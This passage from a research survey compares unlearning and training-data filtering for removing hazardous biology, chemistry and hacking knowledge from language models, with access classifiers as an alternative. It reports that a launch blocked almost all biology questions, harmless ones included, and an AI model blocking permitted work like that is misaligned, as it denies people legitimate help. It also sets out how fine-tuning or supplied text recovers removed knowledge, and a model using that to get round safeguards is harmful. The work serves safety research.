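Chemistry is the least studied of the three. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn it because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four newer open models that had not undergone unlearning. They scored 78% to 86% on the biology questions and 65% to 77% on the chemistry ones. Each model did 10 to 17 points worse on chemistry, but that may be because the chemistry questions are harder.

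*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning with WMDP's original texts was difficult, especially for biology and for methods other than RMU. The suggested reason is that the hazardous and harmless texts differ in many ways besides danger. If one set is all research papers and the other all encyclopedia articles, for example, a method can do well in training by reacting to style and then fail on WMDP's test questions. The team got around this by building better-matched texts, so the difficulty probably came at least partly from the data rather than from biology itself.

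Cybersecurity seems to depend more on skill, since some WMDP questions require the model to interpret program code, not just remember a fact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that the choice of layer mattered more for these questions than for facts about invented authors, and attributes this to the higher-level reasoning they require. With the right layer, its method cut Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell by less than a point. Unlearning can therefore work on reasoning questions, at least when a model has to pick from four options.

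None of these scores shows whether a model could carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues note that biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images. An unlearned model might fail a virology quiz but still be good at troubleshooting experiments, or the reverse.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied how they filtered the training text. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of scientific papers and practice questions.

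Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers collected for WMDP. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. In a test, the list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The weak filter was the same in the main phase. In the final phase, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of documents in that phase.

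The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Options scored separately" means that the model scored each of the four answers without being shown the other three.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 |
| Questions guessable from the options | 73.33 | 49.14 | 56.79 |
| Remaining questions | 43.20 | 34.68 | 33.87 |
| Options scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
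| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

Filtering had little effect on general ability, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The biology results depend heavily on the test format. On multiple-choice questions that were hard to guess, both filters left about half of the above-chance score. When the model couldn't compare the options, the strong filter left nothing above chance and the weak one left 0.16. Much of the remaining multiple-choice score may therefore come from comparing options rather than knowing the answer, although the two formats use somewhat different sets of questions.

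On ordinary multiple-choice questions, unlearning looks better than filtering. Models treated with RMU kept less than a fifth of their above-chance score. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains small add-on modules to redirect activations on hazardous text, and it too beat filtering on this measure.

The advantage of filtering appears when someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that the filtered models' scores could improve but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

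This success is only relative. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle may not exist for models that learn from protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering can be reversed in these models at relatively low cost, and all the data in that study came from public sources.

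Filtering also did little when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a paper abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. This is a weakness for any model that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model.

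The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to improve on filtering alone. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Perhaps the false texts still taught the models enough about the vocabulary to guess better.

The biggest uncertainty is whether filtering would work as well for larger models. The unfiltered model scored only 52.79% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 78% to 86% for the four open models. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the biology that a filter leaves in.

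### Facts are easier to filter than tendencies

Filtering training data is much less effective at preventing toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

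Their explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any part of the data. This is a hypothesis, and the two experiments also differed in model size and the kind of filter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

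### Filtering and isolating knowledge at the laboratories

Anthropic has published several experiments of this kind. In one, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, leaving two thirds of the above-chance score. Scores on other tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model was barely above chance, so there was little to remove. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The paper combines all the weapon types into one score, so its results don't show whether chemistry is easier to filter out than biology.

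Their experiment also shows that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help when they added it as a second check, and the model's hazardous score went up slightly.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a few dangerous sentences can appear in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They either let the model see the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

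With placeholders, the largest model was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Their written answers to health questions were also correct far less often, so in this case the loss wasn't limited to multiple-choice tests. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

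Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the unwanted knowledge but confined it to parameters that they could delete. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), works like this:

1. The developer reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, only the reserved parameters change.
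3. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The main benefit of SGTM is that mislabelled text does less harm. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computing power.

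Both studies measured how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting text on the removed subject. The table sets the figure for RMU to 1, so a higher number means slower relearning.

| Method | Biology (254 million parameters) | Medicine (1.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 6.5–7.1 | 1.5 |
| Seeing target tokens without learning to predict them | – | 3 |
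| Replacing target tokens with placeholders | – | 13 |
| SGTM | 7.1 | – |

Undoing RMU in the biology model took 13 million tokens, while undoing SGTM took 92 million. RMU is the easiest to undo in both studies, but their results for document filtering differ widely. One possible reason is that the biology study used Wikipedia articles, which mostly stick to one subject, whereas the medical study used general web pages, where medical sentences are more likely to be scattered through other text. If so, filtering whole documents would miss more of them.

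Adding suppression to filtering may help further. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text and interrupted the training with gradient ascent steps on medical text. Training the model to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. This experiment also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and it measured how well the model predicts text.

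These methods require developers to plan before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that has already learned it. With SGTM's masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after those parts were removed. The rule keeps new knowledge out of the rest of the network but doesn't remove what is already there, so the proposed method adds steps to move it.

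Other researchers want some users to keep access to dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts each sensitive subject in a separate module, which a developer can switch on or off. The 800-million-parameter test model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Switching modules off gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data. Anthropic cautions that nobody has tested the method at the scale of its leading models, that none of its Claude models use it, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

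*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model, putting a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, and then teaching the model to refuse. It reports that models refuse more precisely when they know more about the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford's results only partly agree. After the same refusal training, their model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary ones. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might find it hard to block one medical subject and allow another.

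Not every developer filters for weapons knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data but defers detection tailored to individual harms.

### How far the comparison with images goes

Some findings about image models also apply to language models. As with ESD and UCE, removal by RMU looks nearly complete in a direct test, but the removed knowledge takes little effort to recover. Removal also mainly damages closely related concepts, such as virology when the target is dangerous biology, or donkeys when the target is horses. But the studies of dangerous knowledge don't measure κ, so "entangled" is only a loose description in their case.

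Breadth is a much weaker parallel between image and language models. Violence is hard to erase from image models because many scenes can show it without the prompt naming it. A field like virology contains many facts, but it also has a distinctive vocabulary that a filter can search for. That may be why such a large domain can be easier to filter than a narrow behaviour. A broad field may still be hard to remove after training, because an edit would have to cover all those facts.

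When a language model answers a question from related knowledge, it does something similar to an image model drawing a concept from its parts, but choosing one of four options is much easier than producing the answer. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image model produced more unsafe outputs after fine-tuning on safe pictures, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models didn't score higher on biology after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Specialised biology may therefore be more like Batman than like violence, in that a model needs to have seen it in training. The two experiments differ too much to do more than suggest this.

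It is still unknown how the frequency of hazardous facts in training data affects unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues found that facts mentioned often were harder to unlearn, but the WMDP studies don't measure how often each answer appears in training. Hazardous details are probably rarer than a fact such as China's capital, which should make them easier to remove. However, the general biology that helps a model infer them is common in training data, and developers want to keep it.

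## Predicting difficulty and choosing what to target

Before removing a capability, a developer wants to know how well the removal will work and what else it will damage. Researchers have proposed several ways to predict this, mostly for language models. These methods can rank examples within one dataset, but no one has shown that they can compare targets as different as a face and a skill. For now, developers choose targets mostly based on general arguments about what makes concepts hard to erase.

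### Reading difficulty from a model's circuits

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) score each example by the circuit the model uses to answer it. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components, such as its attention heads, that matter most for a particular prediction. To find one, a program estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from an altered input, or no signal at all.

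The score compares an example's circuit with two reference circuits:

1. A search runs trial unlearning and looks for examples whose loss rises a lot (easy to forget) and examples whose loss stays low (hard to forget).
2. The team repeats this five times with different random seeds and keeps the examples that the search picks every time.
3. A program extracts one circuit for the easy examples and one for the hard examples, both from the original model.
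4. It then measures how similar a new example's circuit is to the easy circuit ($s_E$) and to the hard one ($s_H$).

The circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD) is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

An example that matches the easy circuit exactly scores 0, and one that matches the hard circuit exactly scores 1. An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33.

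The main test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues used the score to pick an easy set and a hard set, then unlearned each with the same settings as TOFU's default set. The table shows how much the model's answers differed from the originals, and higher numbers mean more forgetting. The value before unlearning was 22.0. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on everything else, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the target words.

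| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Mean | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The hard set was harder to forget than the default with all four methods, by 14.1 points on average. The easy set was only 3.3 points easier. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge. In a second test on film recommendation models, the hard sets scored about 20 points below the default and the easy sets about six points above it.

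Easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and hard ones more on connections close to the output. This is only a difference of degree. For example, one connection leading straight to the output appeared in 36% of hard circuits and 20% of easy ones.

The score sorts examples into groups well, but there are several reasons to doubt that it can forecast difficulty. It depends on trial unlearning to find the reference examples, which took about an hour for this small model. The results compare whole sets, so they don't show how closely a single example's score tracks how well the model forgets it. They also include only one figure for the model before unlearning, so part of the gap between the sets may predate unlearning.

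On TOFU, the score also had a correlation of −0.27 with the older, stability-based measure of difficulty in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, though two measures of the same kind of difficulty should rise together. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two capture different things. If so, at least one of them misses a lot of what makes an example hard to forget.

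The models in the TOFU test learned the facts through fine-tuning, which probably makes those facts easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Nobody has yet tested the score on dangerous knowledge or on an image generator.

### Barriers between two unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, reused the easy and hard sets to test another possible sign of difficulty. They unlearned the same examples twice with different random seeds, which gives two sets of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. They then looked for a smooth curve between them:

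$$w(t) = (1-t)\,\big[(1-t)\,w_1 + t\,m\big] + t\,\big[(1-t)\,m + t\,w_2\big]$$

Training sets the middle point $m$, and each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives another model along the curve. If all these models forget roughly as well as the two at the ends, the ends are "connected". A barrier is a stretch of the curve where forgetting is worse than at either end. Cheng and Amiri expected harder examples to produce larger barriers.

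The largest barrier was 10.3 for the easy set, 18.1 for the default set and 18.5 for the hard set. This measure separates easy examples from the rest but barely distinguishes hard from default, whereas the circuit score showed its biggest difference between those two sets.

Barriers also depend on how much data the model has to forget. On the smallest model, the barrier fell from 18.1 to 2.9 as the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the data, and Cheng and Amiri note that smoother curves came with worse unlearning. A low barrier could therefore mean either that the examples were easy to forget or that neither model forgot them. The test also needs two finished unlearning runs, so developers can't use it to predict difficulty in advance.

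### Earlier worst-case tests and a forecast of damage

The search for easy and hard examples goes back to *Challenging Forgets* (2024), in which Fan, Liu and colleagues set out to find a tougher test than forgetting random pictures. Their method alternates between unlearning a chosen set of training pictures and revising the set to keep the model's loss on it low. Because it needs the training data and many rounds of unlearning, it is useful for stress-testing but not for predicting difficulty in advance.

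They tested it mainly on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they removed a random tenth of the pictures and retrained the model, which then mislabelled 5.28% of the missing ones. When the missing tenth was the worst-case set, the retrained model labelled every missing picture correctly. These pictures seem so ordinary that the model can learn the same thing from the remaining ones, as with the typical cat photos in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

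Relabelling again did badly on these pictures. SalUn's average gap from the retrained model was 24.51 points on the worst-case set, compared with 1.89 on random sets. Fan and colleagues also extended the search for worst-case sets to whole classes and to prompts for an image generator.

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) comes closest to a real forecast, but it predicts collateral damage rather than how well the target disappears. The researchers made language models forget 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics, one set at a time. With gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) rose 5.2-fold on the target passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics.

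They then trained small statistical models to predict the damage from features of the texts, such as the distance between their embeddings. On topics left out of training, the best model explained about 82% of the variation in damage across nine topics. A different model did best on a tenth topic, explaining 71%. Training a predictor requires many unlearning experiments, but a developer can then forecast the damage using only the texts to be forgotten and preserved.

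The unlearning in these experiments was also weak. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target passages fell only from 61.4% to 52.1%, so the forecast may not hold for more thorough removal. For image models, Wang and colleagues suggest measuring κ before erasure as a similar warning, but they have tested it only on objects.

### The case for narrow targets

Without a reliable forecast, a developer can still reason from the properties of the target:

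1. Erasure works best on targets that have few descriptions, overlap little with other concepts and are hard to rebuild from parts.
2. Many harmful capabilities have many descriptions, overlap a lot with useful ones and are easy to rebuild.
3. Developers should therefore erase narrow targets and rely on other measures for the rest.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge and may not depend on any particular training example. For example, a model that has unlearned how to exploit a security flaw might work it out again from basic programming concepts. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the target is a specific piece of data.

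The claim about which targets are easiest is generally true, but each property affects a different result. Having many descriptions mainly causes indirect leakage, while overlap with other concepts mainly causes collateral damage. Concepts that a model can rebuild may survive even if developers remove every example of them before training.

The method can matter as much as the target. Choosing a better replacement made dogs nearly as easy to suppress as corgis, and *TEA* almost stopped adversarial prompts from producing nudity on an old model. Narrow targets can also reappear, as celebrities did when researchers fine-tuned models erased with ESD. These properties can therefore help identify the risks of an erasure, but they don't measure its difficulty.

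### Do harmful capabilities really overlap with useful ones?

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless answers covering 68 concepts that people can use either way. The most common was cybersecurity, with 302 pairs. They taught language models both kinds of answer, then tried to remove only the harmful ones.

Current methods struggled to separate harmful from harmless uses of a concept. On a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the harmless answers reduced similarity to the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, but it also reduced similarity to the harmless ones from 0.70 to 0.09. How well a model separated the two uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, which gives some support for choosing targets carefully.

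But these scores compare wording, so they probably exaggerate the loss of useful knowledge. The model scored only 0.18 on the harmless questions before it learned the reference answers, although it could presumably answer many of them in its own words. The researchers had also just taught it the harmful answers, and removing those is different from removing a skill it acquired in pretraining.

Other work suggests that harmful and useful knowledge are partly separable. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, recorded four models' activations on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In the layers chosen for editing, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these activations, on average. The method changes the model only in the remaining directions, much as Lee and colleagues protected concepts related to an erased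 style.

With fine-tuning restricted in this way, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% on a Qwen model, and accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at 100%. On a Gemma model, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

A version that edits the weights by formula also preserved harmless answers almost perfectly, but it had little effect on scores for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Gemma's score dropped only two points, from 41.1% to 39.1%, and Granite's dropped from 38.4% to 31.5%. The models kept 0.88 and 0.49 of their above-chance scores, compared with about 0.2 for RMU on other models. Even when many directions can be edited safely, the hazardous skill may not lie in them. If hacking uses the same directions as ordinary security work, protecting the ordinary work also preserves the ability to hack.

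The evidence therefore supports the claim that hacking skills overlap with useful ones, but not that the two are inseparable. The claim that models can rebuild dangerous capabilities from harmless knowledge has less support, because Barez and colleagues argue for it with examples and don't test it by removing a capability and checking whether the model rebuilds it.

### Three objections

Some hazardous details may be easier to remove than the argument assumes, because they are rare. Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts were easier to unlearn than common ones. An unusual step in making a pathogen more dangerous could be one of these rare facts, although nobody has counted how often such details appear in training data. The objection is weaker for hacking, which relies on common programming knowledge. If anything, the finding is a reason to pick narrow targets, as long as the model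 can't infer the missing detail from ordinary science.

A more serious problem is that narrow removal leaves substitutes. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has unlearned one way to make a harmful chemical might suggest another. If an attacker could use any of ten equally good techniques, making the model forget one would hardly matter. But if nine of them required an expert and one didn't, removing the easy one could matter a great deal.

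Erasing the easiest targets may therefore be the least useful. Narrow removal makes most sense when generating the target is itself harmful, as with a real person's face or home address, or when an attacker has no good alternative to the target.

Some collateral damage may also be worth accepting. κ estimates how much an erasure will harm related concepts, but not how much people need them. Most users of a general chatbot could do without advanced virology if removing it made a catastrophe less likely, but a vaccine researcher could not. Erasure can also reduce safety. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

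### Six targets compared

The table assesses six possible targets by these properties. "Measured" means researchers have measured the property or a direct effect of it, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement based on related evidence.

| Target | Ways to describe it | Overlap with other concepts | Rebuilding it | Frequency in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Few (inferred) | Unclear, since studies conflict (measured) | Hard without pictures of the person (inferred) | Varies widely (measured) |
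| An artist's style | Depends on the artist (inferred) | High with similar artists (measured) | Possible from a few dozen paintings (measured) | Varies widely (measured) |
| An object class | Often many (inferred) | κ from 0.27 to 0.89 (measured) | Hard without examples (measured) | Often high (inferred) |
| Nudity | Many scenes, but one keyword covers most (measured) | High with pictures of people (inferred) | Partly possible after filtering (measured) | Unclear, since captions may omit it (inferred) |
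| A specific hazardous fact | Few (inferred) | Moderate with nearby science (inferred) | Depends on the fact (inferred) | Probably low (inferred) |
| General hacking skill | Very many (inferred) | High with programming and security (partly measured) | Probably easy (inferred) | High for the skills it draws on (inferred) |

The evidence is thinnest for the two dangerous targets, where seven of the eight entries are inferred. A named person is probably the best candidate for erasure, though the face may return after fine-tuning. A specific hazardous fact also looks suitable if the developer checks whether the model can still work it out. General hacking skill looks like a poor target on every property.

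Nudity is an intermediate case. It has a recognisable appearance, and recent methods remove most of it from older models, but a developer would probably still want to check the generated images.

### Claude Fable 5: limiting access instead

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) recommends controlling who can use a capability. Unlearning removes the capability for everyone, while a model trained to refuse harmful requests has to infer a user's intentions from the request. A professional testing a company's defences might type the same request as a criminal.

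Anthropic took an approach of this kind with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 is the same model released without some of the safeguards. The skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it, so removing them would probably have made Fable 5 a worse programmer.

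Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If they flagged it as high-risk, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered in Fable 5's place. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Fable 5's classifiers therefore removed most of the new model's hacking advantage without changing what it had learned. This is probably weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop attackers who disguise their requests.

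The safeguards also caused plenty of collateral damage. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones, rather than delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still couldn't help with professional work in areas such as virology and drug development.

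Blocking almost all biology was at least as indiscriminate as an aggressive erasure, but much easier to undo. Anthropic could narrow the block by changing a classifier and offer looser safeguards to people whose work it had verified. A developer who had removed the biology from the model would have had to retrain the model to restore it.

Cybersecurity is still hard to divide this way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Fable models can help with routine security tasks, but that users should expect frequent switches to a weaker model. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads. These checks could help with a weakness of filtering training data, since the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it.

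All of this depends on Anthropic running the model on its own computers. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run it without the classifiers, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on this approach. Such a developer could filter specialised biology out of the training data. Filtering out hacking would probably have to remove so much ordinary programming that the more realistic choice is whether to publish the weights at all.
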